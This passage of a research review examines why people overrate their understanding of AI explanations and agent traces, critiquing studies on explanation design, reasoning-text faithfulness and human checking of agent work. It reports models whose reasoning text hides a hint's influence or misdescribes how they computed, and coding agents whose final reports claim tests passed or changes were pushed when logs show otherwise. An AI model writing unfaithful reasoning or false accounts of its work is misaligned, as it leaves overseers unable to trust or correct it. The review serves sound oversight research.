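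People who wrongly answered "true" or "false" to an open statement were also more confident than people who correctly answered "cannot infer", and the difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the complete model. This difference may overstate how badly people judge their own understanding, because "cannot infer" is an ambiguous answer. A person may choose it because she sees that the chart does not settle the matter, or because she does not understand the chart. In the second case she will report low confidence and still be marked correct, which would lower the average confidence for correct answers. Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident quarter of participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than everyone else did, but this compares different people and does not show what each person did when she was unsure.

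The paper's title refers to its claim that people misread easier explanations more. Participants found the map and the bar chart easiest, understood their contents best, and did worst on what these explanations left out. But participants found the complete model hard and over-interpreted it nearly as much, and its differences from the two easy explanations were not statistically significant. Only the smallest-change explanation clearly differed from the others. Each explanation also had its own statements, which may have differed in difficulty. The study therefore supports a general rule about easy explanations only fairly weakly. It better supports the more modest claim that understanding an explanation's contents well does little to keep readers from over-interpreting it, since people who scored higher on the settled statements did not do significantly better on the open ones.

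The description of Ms. Pac-Man's next move is an extreme case of an incomplete explanation, because participants had to supply her goal themselves. If filling in such gaps makes people confident, they should remain confident about questions an explanation does not address, and become less confident when someone points out the gap.

### Assuming that the machine reasons as people do

When readers fill a gap in an explanation, the most obvious source is their own way of reasoning. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, suggest that people project their own reasoning onto an AI and so feel that they understand it.

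In one study, 112 people in the US judged whether somebody earned more than $100,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants made a guess, saw the AI's prediction, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw how confident the AI was, and a third saw its general error rates as well. The fourth saw all of this plus two charts, one showing how much each fact had influenced this prediction and the other how much each fact mattered on average. After each of 16 cases, participants rated how much they agreed that they understood the AI's decision-making. At the end, they answered nine questions that tested their actual understanding.

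People who saw the charts rated their understanding about the same as people who saw only predictions (p = 0.77), but they did much better on the test. They were better at naming the facts that mattered overall, identifying which changes would alter a prediction, and predicting the AI's decisions, but no better at spotting its mistakes. When asked which fact had most influenced the prediction for a particular person, 64% of those who had seen the charts answered correctly, compared with nobody in the other three groups.

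Papantonis and Belle suggest projection as an interpretation but did not test it directly. Two of their results support it. Participants felt they understood the AI better when they were sure of their own answer, and this feeling was strongest when the AI was also confident. Being sure about someone's salary is not evidence of how an AI reached its prediction, so it should not have affected how well participants felt they understood the AI.

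Nobody in three groups, probably about 84 people, could name the fact the AI had relied on most. If they had guessed at random, some would almost certainly have got it right. They seem to have shared a wrong idea of what the AI relied on, most likely because they assumed it relied on what they would have used themselves. This was only one question, though, and its answer may have been unusually surprising.

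These findings suggest that explanations are not the only cause of overconfidence, since self-reported understanding exceeded tested understanding the most among people who had seen no explanation. However, the ratings may have been equal because two opposite effects cancelled out. The people who saw the charts also saw the AI's confidence and error rates, and the groups that saw this information without charts gave lower ratings. Adding the charts to the same information raised ratings significantly (p = 0.007), so the charts probably did make people feel that they understood more, and their actual understanding was also higher. The groups were also small, at about 28 people each, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the people who saw the charts and those who saw only predictions.

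If projection is an important cause, people should feel they understand an agent best when it does what they would have done. They should also do badly at recognising strange goals, as participants in the Ms. Pac-Man survey did with the next-action sentence. A reviewer could also feel she understands an agent with a hidden fault if she watches it while it behaves sensibly.

### False statements that readers do not notice

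An explanation written by a language model may include hallucinations, which are details the model made up. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) developed a way to reduce them in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. Their method trains a decision tree to imitate an agent, finds the branch that leads to the agent's current action, and has a language model put that branch into words. They compared these explanations with ones from a language model that had seen only examples of the agent's earlier moves.

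The agents in the study work in a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explore every room first, while others clear rubble and treat victims as soon as they find them. The researchers looked at moments when an agent's move fit either strategy. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases if it had the branch, and in none if it had only the examples. Without the branch, it misidentified the move as an attempt to rescue people.

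This suggests one reason false statements might be hard to notice. The language model assumed what most people would assume about a rescue robot, so a reader would find nothing odd in the text. The invented statement would then confirm the reader's assumption, and that assumption would make the statement easier to believe.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 university students to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The tree-based explanations led to more accurate predictions than the example-based ones, but the students showed no clear preference for them. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but said they liked it just as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent. They apparently judged the explanation by whether it was plausible rather than whether it was true of that agent.

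Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark anything factually wrong or illogical. These marks had no significant relationship to the actual false statements, and the researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. The study is too small to support this conclusion. The odds that participants would mark an explanation were about 1.6 times as high when it contained a false statement, but a 95% interval calculated from the published standard error runs from about 0.3 to 10, which is consistent with both complete failure and quite good detection.

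The study did not measure confidence or self-reported understanding either. At most, it shows how readers could fail to notice that an explanation is false, and we have to infer that they would feel they had understood. On this account, readers should catch errors they can check against what they see, such as a mention of rubble in a visibly empty room, and miss errors about why the agent moved. Zhang and colleagues analysed all the errors together, so their results do not test this. A similar problem arises when people read the reasoning text of a language-model agent.

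### Ease of reading

People cannot directly measure how well they have understood something, so they judge by signs such as how easy it was to process. A short, clear text can therefore leave readers feeling well informed even when it contains little information. This may partly explain why people in Shymanski and colleagues' experiment were as satisfied with an assistant that gave empty explanations as with one that gave useful ones.

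Chromik and colleagues take the term "easiness effect" from research on popular science writing and apply it to simple explanations of complex AI. Scharrer and colleagues reported in 2017 that popular articles make lay readers more likely to underestimate how much they depend on experts. A manager would make the equivalent mistake with an agent if she read a simple summary and decided that she no longer needed to ask the engineer.

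Most of the evidence on explanations of AI is indirect. Koch suggests that fluent, detailed prose may lead readers to rate their own understanding higher, and cites Steyvers and colleagues' finding about longer explanations. But the 301 participants in that research judged a language model's answers, not their own understanding, and longer text is not necessarily easier to read.

The AI's confidence may have a separate effect. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Koch also reviews, people became more confident in their own judgements when the AI expressed more confidence, and this persisted after the AI was no longer present. Papantonis and Belle's participants likewise felt they understood the AI better when its predictions were confident.

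Finding an explanation easy is some evidence of having understood it. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study gave the highest ease ratings to the explanations whose contents they had grasped best. They had understood the chart but wrongly assumed that it answered the question. Similarly, a reader who finds a description of Ms. Pac-Man's next move easy does know which way Ms. Pac-Man will go.

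To isolate the effect of ease, researchers would have to give people the same information in an easy and a difficult form. If ease itself raises confidence, people should be more confident with the easy form even if they are no more accurate. The sentence and the reward forecast in the Ms. Pac-Man survey differed in content as well as ease, so the survey can't separate the two effects.

### Whether difficulty and noise are enough

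Sceptics can explain much of this evidence more simply. Questions about an unfamiliar AI are hard, so the hard-easy effect and random errors in ratings could produce overconfidence without any special feeling of understanding. Xuan and colleagues note that their participants were most overconfident on the harder questions, and they connect this to earlier work on difficulty. The contrast between explanations and facts in the original research on explanatory depth may also reflect difficulty, because explaining how a crossbow works may be harder than recalling a capital city.

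Difficulty and random error explain changes in confidence less well when the question stays the same. Participants in Chromik and colleagues' video-call study lowered their ratings by 0.65 points after writing an explanation, although the AI was no harder to understand than before and nobody had told them how they were doing. Random error should have left the average roughly unchanged. A comparison group that wrote about something else would have made the evidence stronger, since people may lower a rating simply because a researcher asks for it again. Steyvers and colleagues' result is also hard to explain by difficulty, if people really did become more confident when only the length of the explanation changed.

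The strongest evidence is for an illusion of explanatory depth. Filling in and projection are also plausible, but the difficulty of the tasks could account for much of the overconfidence in those experiments. A larger study is needed to establish whether people fail to notice false statements.

### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would include a group that sees no explanation, measure confidence as a probability, and compare groups on equally difficult questions. The last requirement is hard to meet because a good explanation makes the questions easier for the people who see it. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about something the explanation leaves out.

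The Ms. Pac-Man agents would suit this well. One group would see only the game screen, and another would see the screen and the sentence describing the next move. Participants in both groups would divide 100 points among the four possible goals according to how likely they thought each was. Someone who had no idea of the goal could give 25 points to each. Since the sentence contains almost no information about the goal, the two groups should be about equally accurate.

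If difficulty and noise fully explain the overconfidence, the groups should also be equally confident. If the sentence creates a feeling of understanding, the people who see it should give their chosen goal more points without being right more often. Projection could also make both groups equally confident, so the researchers would need to compare agents with ordinary goals and agents with strange ones. They could use a pilot study to choose scenes in which people recognise both kinds of goal equally often. If projection contributes to overconfidence, people should then be more confident about the agents that appear to behave sensibly.

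The researchers could test for the illusion of explanatory depth by asking half of each group to write down how the agent chooses its moves before dividing their points. The other half would spend the same time describing the screen. If the illusion is present, only the people who tried to explain the agent should become less confident.

The experiment would not have to be very large. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people's average confidence had a standard deviation of about 17 points. With that much variation, 47 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in confidence between people who did and did not see the sentence. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 190 per group.

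## Reading the reasoning and action records of language-model agents

The Ms. Pac-Man agents produced no text, so the researchers had to write the descriptions of them. A language-model agent writes out a plan, comments on its work as it goes and sums up at the end, usually in clear and sensible English. People who read such fluent prose may not notice that anything still needs explaining.

### What a trace contains

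A trace is the written record of an agent's plans, reasoning and actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the traces of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent uses a web browser. These traces include the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Many language models also produce reasoning text, working through a problem step by step before they answer.

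The language model generates the plan, the reasoning text and the final answer, while the surrounding software records the commands, file edits and screenshots. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used this difference to compare what coding agents reported with what they did.

Readers often see only part of the reasoning text. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) note in *When the Chain Breaks* that products such as ChatGPT often summarise or hide it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 coding sessions and found that only 670 contained any reasoning text, with a median passage length of 40 characters.

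An agent's trace can mislead a reader in two ways. First, the text may be unfaithful to what drove the agent. For example, an agent may write that it chose the 9.40 train because it was the cheapest, when it would have chosen whichever train came first on the page. Even a reader who understood the text perfectly would learn the wrong reason. Second, the reader may misjudge how the agent used the text. She may think that a sentence comparing the fares settled the choice, when deleting that sentence would have changed nothing. Either problem can leave her confident and wrong, but more faithful text would prevent only the first.

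### Unfaithful text

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that reasoning text is often unfaithful. In one case, researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Besides calculating, it used something like a lookup table for sums such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Most readers would accept this explanation because they would do the sum that way themselves.

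In other tests, researchers put an answer into the question as a hint. The models usually adopted that answer and gave reasons for it, though they would often have chosen differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that such tests can overstate how unfaithful the written reasoning is, though they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

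A careful reader can spot some of these problems. For example, Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in their reasoning text and correct it without saying so. A model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 when it should be 13, then use 13 in the next calculation. But to discover the effect of a hint, someone has to change the question and compare the answers. The lookup table left no sign in the text, so only examining the model's internal activity could reveal it.

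Researchers, too, often treat reasoning text as an accurate account of how a model works. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers about reasoning text and estimated that 21.7% relied on it in this way, either in their main method or in a claim about safety. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. These are rough estimates, because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

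### Misread text

Levy and colleagues tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones. They used 15 school maths problems that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, could both solve, and treated each sentence of the models' reasoning as a step. To find out whether an earlier step influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier step, left everything else in place, and had the model write the later step again. In symbols, step c influences step t if

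M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

where q is the maths problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the steps so far, M gives the model's next sentence, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers made each model always choose its likeliest next word, so that the new sentence would not differ just by chance. Another language model judged whether the meaning had changed, and they discarded borderline cases.

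Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, participants saw a reasoning text with one step marked and had to pick, from four earlier steps, the only one that would change the marked step if deleted. As a hint, they saw how the changed step would begin.

One problem was to work out how many metres James runs in total if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked step was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began writing about what to find first. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that restated the problem, because it contains the 60-metre figure.

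Another problem asked for the price of 16 glasses. The model reached a total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants who agreed on an answer chose the sentence that worked out the discounted price, but the self-check depended on the model's opening words, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted those words, the model went straight on to state the total.

Participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best of them scored 48%. They had a financial incentive to do well and took a median of 44 seconds per question. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference.

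The average hides a large difference between the two models. Participants were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% of the time about Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have had shared expectations about how reasoning works that fitted DeepSeek-R1's text better than Qwen-3's. But with only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual questions could account for much of this difference.

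When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer to a question, the most popular answer was right 40% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 42%, but the 40% in its main text must be correct because there were 25 such questions, and ten right answers make 40% while eleven make 44%. If the popular answers had been chosen at random, at least ten would have been right about 7% of the time. A colleague's agreement may therefore be weak evidence that a reviewer has read a trace correctly, because the colleague is likely to misread it in the same way.

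Levy and colleagues measured confidence only by asking each person to rate, from 1 to 5, how well they expected to do. They do not report the average rating, so their study shows that people were inaccurate but not that they were overconfident. People who expected to do well scored no better than the others (correlation −0.09). But luck probably accounts for about half of the variation in scores, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

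The deletion method also has limits. The sentence restating James's problem may have been unnecessary only because the model could still use the original problem. Someone who chose that sentence could have been right that the model used the figure of 60 metres and wrong only about the effect of deleting the sentence. Because the models always chose the most likely next word, a tiny change in probability could also have produced a different sentence. Repeating each deletion many times with some randomness in the choice of words would show which influences were strong.

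The test also covers only one of the abilities involved in understanding an agent. A reader who cannot tell which remark prompted a calculation may still see that the calculation is wrong, and finding the mistake is usually more important when checking an agent's work.

### Checking the work of a browser-using agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this more practical ability in three experiments with Magentic-UI. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two experiments.

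In the first, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing tuna appetisers from a recipe website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The final result was wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts, excluding runs that ended because of technical problems or ran out of time.

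Some of these errors came from false statements in the trace. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to her pizza order, read in the trace that all three items were in the basket, and believed it, although the browser showed only two. In other cases the trace contained the necessary information but participants missed it. For six participants, the agent could not find the aquarium's youth price and used an estimate, and only three of them noticed. Most participants found the traces long-winded or repetitive.

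The researchers then designed an interface to make checking easier. It listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the agent's assumptions. Each item linked to the relevant part of the trace. In the third experiment, 12 new participants judged whether the agent's answers to eight questions were correct, using the new interface for four and the original trace for the other four. Half of the answers were wrong. After each judgement, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

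| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they identified a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
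| Average confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, but only because participants rejected two fewer correct answers. They missed 11 errors with each interface, and were more confident about the ones they missed with the new one.

### How large and how certain these effects are

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. This puts seconds, percentages and ratings on a common scale. For two separate sets of judgements,

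g = (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂) / s

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation within the two sets combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of judgements. The first bracket corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For confidence in missed errors, the averages differ by 1.18 points and s is about 1.34, which gives 0.88, and the correction reduces this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

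The other main results were −0.65 for the time taken to find an error, a medium-sized saving, and 0.18 for accuracy. All the main results are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect on confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so accuracy could improve a lot or decline moderately. The interval for time includes a slight increase in the time taken.

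Even these intervals may be too narrow for the comparisons of time and of confidence in missed errors. For example, they treat the 22 missed errors as independent, although all 22 came from just 12 people. The two sets of missed errors may also have involved different people and different questions.

The experiment still gives some evidence of how useful people's confidence was for finding mistakes. With the original trace, average confidence was 4.5 for correct judgements and 3.3 for mistaken ones, so a manager who rechecked the least confident judgements would have tended to find the mistakes. With the new interface, the averages were 4.5 and 4.8, so the same rechecking would probably have missed them. If a larger study confirms this, the interface both raised people's confidence and removed their ability to tell their correct judgements from their mistaken ones.

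One likely reason is the row of green ticks beside the requirements. The researchers prepared the interface by hand from the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The interface repeated the agent's mistakes in a form that looked like an independent check. One participant said it seemed "100% confident" because of the tick.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

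In the second experiment, the researchers compared three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of requirements and assumptions. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and half of them gave this as a reason at least once. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

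An agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake, such as visiting the right website, opening the right page and copying down the wrong price. A summary of its steps will then look correct. Participants identified only 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on process, compared with 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the list of requirements. But each kind of summary came with different questions, so some of this difference may be due to how hard the questions were.

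Considering the agent's process helped six participants find errors or gaps. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, which the task required. But a language model can produce a sensible-looking process for a wrong answer almost as easily as for a right one. Suppose the process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, and that half of all answers are right. A reader who sees a reasonable process should then raise her confidence only from 50% to about 53%, and she will be overconfident if she raises it much further.

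Participants compared the agent's process with what they would have done, which resembles the projection that Papantonis and Belle proposed. One said he double-checked when the two differed. Checking this way, he will notice when an agent does something strange, but he will miss a small mistake by an agent that approaches the task as he would.

Long reasoning texts can be hard to follow. Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find the errors in one. Several said it was too long, and four could not trace conclusions back to their premises because the text had so many branches and corrections. Readers who struggle in this way may at least realise that they have not understood the reasoning, whereas a tidy summary would not alert them.

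### What closing reports leave out

Many people who use coding agents read only the agent's final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the software's logs of the agents' actions. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the logged actions.

This figure makes the reports seem worse than they are, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Even a perfectly accurate report would have left out most of the actions, and few developers would want a list of every file the agent opened. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a developer cannot tell from how much a report leaves out that something went wrong.

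The reports' claims matter more than their omissions, because an unsupported claim leaves the reader sure of something nobody has checked. About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but according to the log it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another agent reported sending its changes to the shared repository, though the log contained no such command.

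It is not clear how common this is. A language model labelled 35.3% of claims as unsupported by the log, but its labels agreed poorly with the researchers' own reading of 99 claims, and its errors usually favoured the agent. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the figure.

They also found that reports resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it, which could lead a reader to believe that the agent had done what it intended. The correlation of 0.55 is weaker evidence for this finding than it appears, because the scoring method probably produces part of it. The researchers scored how well the order of actions in each report matched the plan, minus how well it matched the log. If an agent carried out its whole plan in order, everything in the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the score cannot be above zero. It can be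 positive only when the agent departs from the plan.

No human readers took part in this study, so it cannot show how confident these reports make people. A language model that saw only the reports was poor at reconstructing what the agents had done, but it was instructed not to guess at actions the reports did not imply.

### How software practitioners describe their understanding

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, 24.3% said they partly understood, and 0.9% said they did not understand. However, almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. One said he understood "only observable things", meaning the agent's output.

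Yet 62.6% of the survey respondents doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. This percentage and the percentage who claimed full understanding add up to more than 100, so at least 41 of the 115 respondents must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because a developer who claims full understanding may be thinking of the code an agent wrote, which she understands, without knowing what else the agent did.

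Most respondents said they checked their agents' work; 73.9% said they reviewed the changes by hand and 67.0% said they looked at reasoning text, logs or other records. But 42.1% of those who answered a later question said they sometimes skipped or cut back on reading the reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline described generating code, testing it and shipping it without reading any of it.

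Salerno and colleagues did not test anyone's understanding, so their survey cannot establish whether the 73.0% is too high. The respondents were volunteers, and many probably had strong views about agents. The survey does show that experienced users will claim full understanding of systems whose records they do not always read.

### What traces can reveal

Traces can still reveal errors that are not visible in the final answer. In the aquarium task, the final answer was a sum of money, and only the trace showed that the agent had estimated the youth price instead of finding it. Similarly, a developer who reads that all tests passed can check the log to see whether the agent ran any.

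Unfaithful reasoning text can still be useful. Barez and colleagues recommend that people continue to use it for communication and for monitoring models, but not treat it as a sufficient explanation without further checks. They consider a text faithful if it includes the causes that matter, even if it does not describe every internal calculation. A text that omits some of these causes may still show a mistake or a plan the user would not have approved.

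Reading a trace is a better way to find a problem than to rule one out. If the trace shows that the agent guessed a price, the reader has found a definite fault, whatever else the trace omits. Finding nothing wrong is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct. In the third Magentic-UI experiment, participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even though they could see the full trace.

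It is hard to say how much the trace helped participants, because no one judged the answers without it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. A group with web access but no trace would show how many of the 13 errors people would have found anyway.

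## Ways of bringing confidence into line with accuracy

A remedy can reduce overconfidence by making people less sure or by making them right more often. Neither change necessarily improves resolution, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

Most experiments on these remedies measured only one or two of these effects. Most also dealt with people's confidence in their own answers to a problem rather than their confidence that they had understood an AI.

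### Warnings and feedback

An easy remedy for overconfidence is to tell people how often others have failed. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, tried this with 55 students who each built two spreadsheets, one for a company's income and one for a bid to build a wall. Before they started, 28 of the students read that 80% of earlier students had made errors in the income spreadsheet and 40% in the wall spreadsheet. The other 27 read nothing about errors.

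| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of an error, before starting | 37% | 56% |
| Average estimated chance of an error, after finishing | 31% | 43% |
| Students with both spreadsheets correct | 2 of 27 (7%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |

The counts in the last row are calculated from the published percentages. The warning clearly made students less confident before the task, but the difference in confidence after it could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Both groups grew more confident as they worked. Panko attributes this to people feeling safer after they catch some of their own errors.

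Panko describes even the warned students as badly overconfident, but he compares their estimates for a single spreadsheet with the share who got both spreadsheets right. If errors are independent, a student who gives each spreadsheet a 43% chance of containing an error should expect about a 68% chance that at least one of the two does. Among the warned students, 75% made an error in at least one, so their estimates were not far off. For the unwarned students, the same calculation gives 52%, but the actual figure was 93%.

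The improvement in accuracy is less certain because it depends on five students, and an ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.075. Panko did not report whether the students who expected errors were the ones who made them, so readers can't assess resolution from this experiment.

Researchers could similarly warn participants in the Ms. Pac-Man survey that people who read the next-action sentence name the right goal only 29% of the time. This might make participants less sure and more careful. But the warning applies equally to every answer, so participants couldn't use it to tell which of their own answers are wrong.

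Feedback can reduce overconfidence by showing people their mistakes. Panko cites one study in which overconfidence fell over a long series of questions when people were told after each one whether they were right, and another in which people lost their overconfidence after feedback on five deceptively difficult problems. Experience without such feedback helps much less. Expert bridge players, who see and analyse the result of every hand, are well calibrated, while blackjack dealers are no better calibrated about blackjack than lay people.

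Feedback does not always bring confidence into line with accuracy. It improved resolution but not calibration in Baranski and Petrusic's perceptual tasks, and many of Baer and colleagues' participants still said they understood the AI after practice with feedback.

### A tutorial on one's own mistakes

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) combined feedback with teaching. Its 249 participants answered difficult logical reasoning questions with four options. They answered each question alone, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They did a set of six questions, then four more, then another set of six, and after each set of six they estimated how many they had got right. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set.

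For half of the participants, the four middle questions were a tutorial. After answering each one, they saw the right answer and, if they had chosen wrongly, an explanation of why it was right and theirs was wrong. The other half answered the same questions without feedback. Half of each group also saw highlighted phrases that explained the AI's answers, but these had no significant effect on accuracy, reliance or self-assessment.

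Among the 87 people in the tutorial group who had misjudged their score on the first set, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 on the second set. He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial was highly effective. But this test compared people with their own earlier estimates rather than with the group that had no tutorial, and it left out the 37 people whose first estimate had been exactly right. Because misjudgements are partly due to chance, a group selected for having misjudged is almost certain to improve somewhat even without a tutorial.

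A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. The average error of the whole tutorial group on the first set, including the people who were exactly right, was about 1.17 questions. If people's errors on the two sets were unrelated, the 87 people would have averaged about 1.17 on the second set even without a tutorial, which is close to their actual average. Some people probably overestimate themselves consistently, so the tutorial may have caused part of the improvement. Running the same test on the untutored half would show how much.

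He and colleagues also found that the tutorial seemed to help people who had overestimated themselves and harm people who had underestimated themselves.

| Estimate of first score | People | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 37 | 73% | 55% |
| Too high | 50 | 46% | 51% |

Grouping people by whether they overestimated their scores produces much of this pattern. Suppose everyone estimates that they got four questions right. Those who got two right have overestimated and those who got five right have underestimated, so the people who overestimate have lower scores even though everyone was equally confident. Scores also depend partly on luck, so on the next set of questions both groups move towards the overall average of 57%.

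The same problem affects the study's main finding about reliance. Among all 249 participants, those who overestimated their first score ended up agreeing with the AI on 59% of the questions, compared with 69% for those who judged their score correctly. He and colleagues infer that overconfident people rely too little on AI. This may be true, but the AI was right two thirds of the time, so people with low scores were bound to disagree with it more often.

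Comparing the two randomly assigned halves avoids this difficulty. On the second set, people who had done the tutorial did not differ significantly in accuracy from those who had not (p = 0.12). They also did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the AI's answer, although this result was closer to the strict threshold that He and colleagues had set (p = 0.05). The tutorial may have made people's estimates of their scores more accurate, but it had no clear effect on the scores themselves. The study did not measure resolution, because participants estimated a total for each set and did not rate individual answers.

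Training people to calibrate their self-confidence could still be worthwhile. According to Koch, Ma and colleagues found in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) that people whose confidence in their own answers was better calibrated relied on AI more rationally and did better when working with it. But knowing how good one is at a task is different from knowing how well one understands the AI that helps with it. A developer could judge her own programming skill accurately and still be wrong about why an agent changed a file.

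### Answering or explaining before seeing help

Some designs make people think before they can accept an AI's advice. He and colleagues summarise a 2021 study in which Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs. In one, people saw the advice only if they asked for it. In another, they made their own decision before seeing the advice and could then revise that decision. In the third, they had to wait for the advice to appear. These designs reduced overreliance, the tendency to follow wrong advice, more than simple explanations did.

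Overreliance can fall without any improvement in resolution, because a person who becomes suspicious of all advice will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The designs also slow people down, most obviously the one that makes them wait, and a supervisor who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day might find the delays intolerable.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer does not prevent overconfidence either. In an experiment by He and colleagues, participants answered every question this way, and 101 of the 249 still overestimated their score on the first set. Participants in Papantonis and Belle's salary experiment also answered first, and those who saw no explanation still felt they understood the AI about as well as those who saw charts. Neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so answering first may have helped somewhat.

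To find out whether they understand the AI, people have to predict what it will decide and then check. Guessing someone's salary tests only what they know about salaries. Koch similarly recommends that people make a prediction before they see the AI's reasoning, which would give them a sign of their own competence that did not depend on how fluent the explanation was. This is a suggestion for designers, not an experimental result.

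Committing to an answer may also make people defend it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied quiz teams that agreed on an answer before seeing the answers of two AI agents. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other agent was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Every team answered first, so the study cannot show whether teams would have been more willing to switch if they had not.

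Explaining a system in one's own words can also lower confidence, as it did for Chromik and colleagues' video-call group. Their study had no group that skipped the writing, so we don't know whether writing taught people anything.

There is some evidence that explaining their reasoning before seeing an AI's answer protects people's skills. Koch reviews a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students either used one of two GPT-4 tutors or were in a control group. Students with the basic tutor performed 48% better while they had its help, but 17% worse than the control group in later tests without it. The other tutor, which Koch describes as making students set out their reasoning before it revealed answers, largely avoided this harm. Koch reports only the students' performance, so these results cover accuracy but not confidence.

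### Explanations that reveal a disagreement

In two experiments, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found that an explanation could help people judge their own ability and decide when to hand a task to an AI. Koch cites their paper, *Knowing (Not) to Know*, as showing that an explanation's effect depends on its design.

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of flats. In the second, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants either made the prediction themselves or delegated it to an AI without seeing its prediction. They also rated their confidence in their own ability to do the task and received no feedback until the end. Before starting, some participants saw charts of how each fact about a flat or borrower affected the AI's predictions in general, with three worked examples.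 The others saw no explanation.

The confidence of people who saw the charts matched their performance more closely. They also delegated more often and chose better which cases to delegate. This happened mainly when the charts showed that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. Von Zahn and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who learns that the AI gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client. She had thought this unimportant, so she becomes less sure of her judgement of new clients and delegates those cases to the AI.

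The working-paper version of *Knowing (Not) to Know* makes a weaker claim about resolution, which is how well confidence tracks performance from case to case. It reports that explanations only partly improved resolution and might make people less confident even where they were doing well. Much of the benefit therefore came from a general drop in confidence, which helped because participants had been overconfident.

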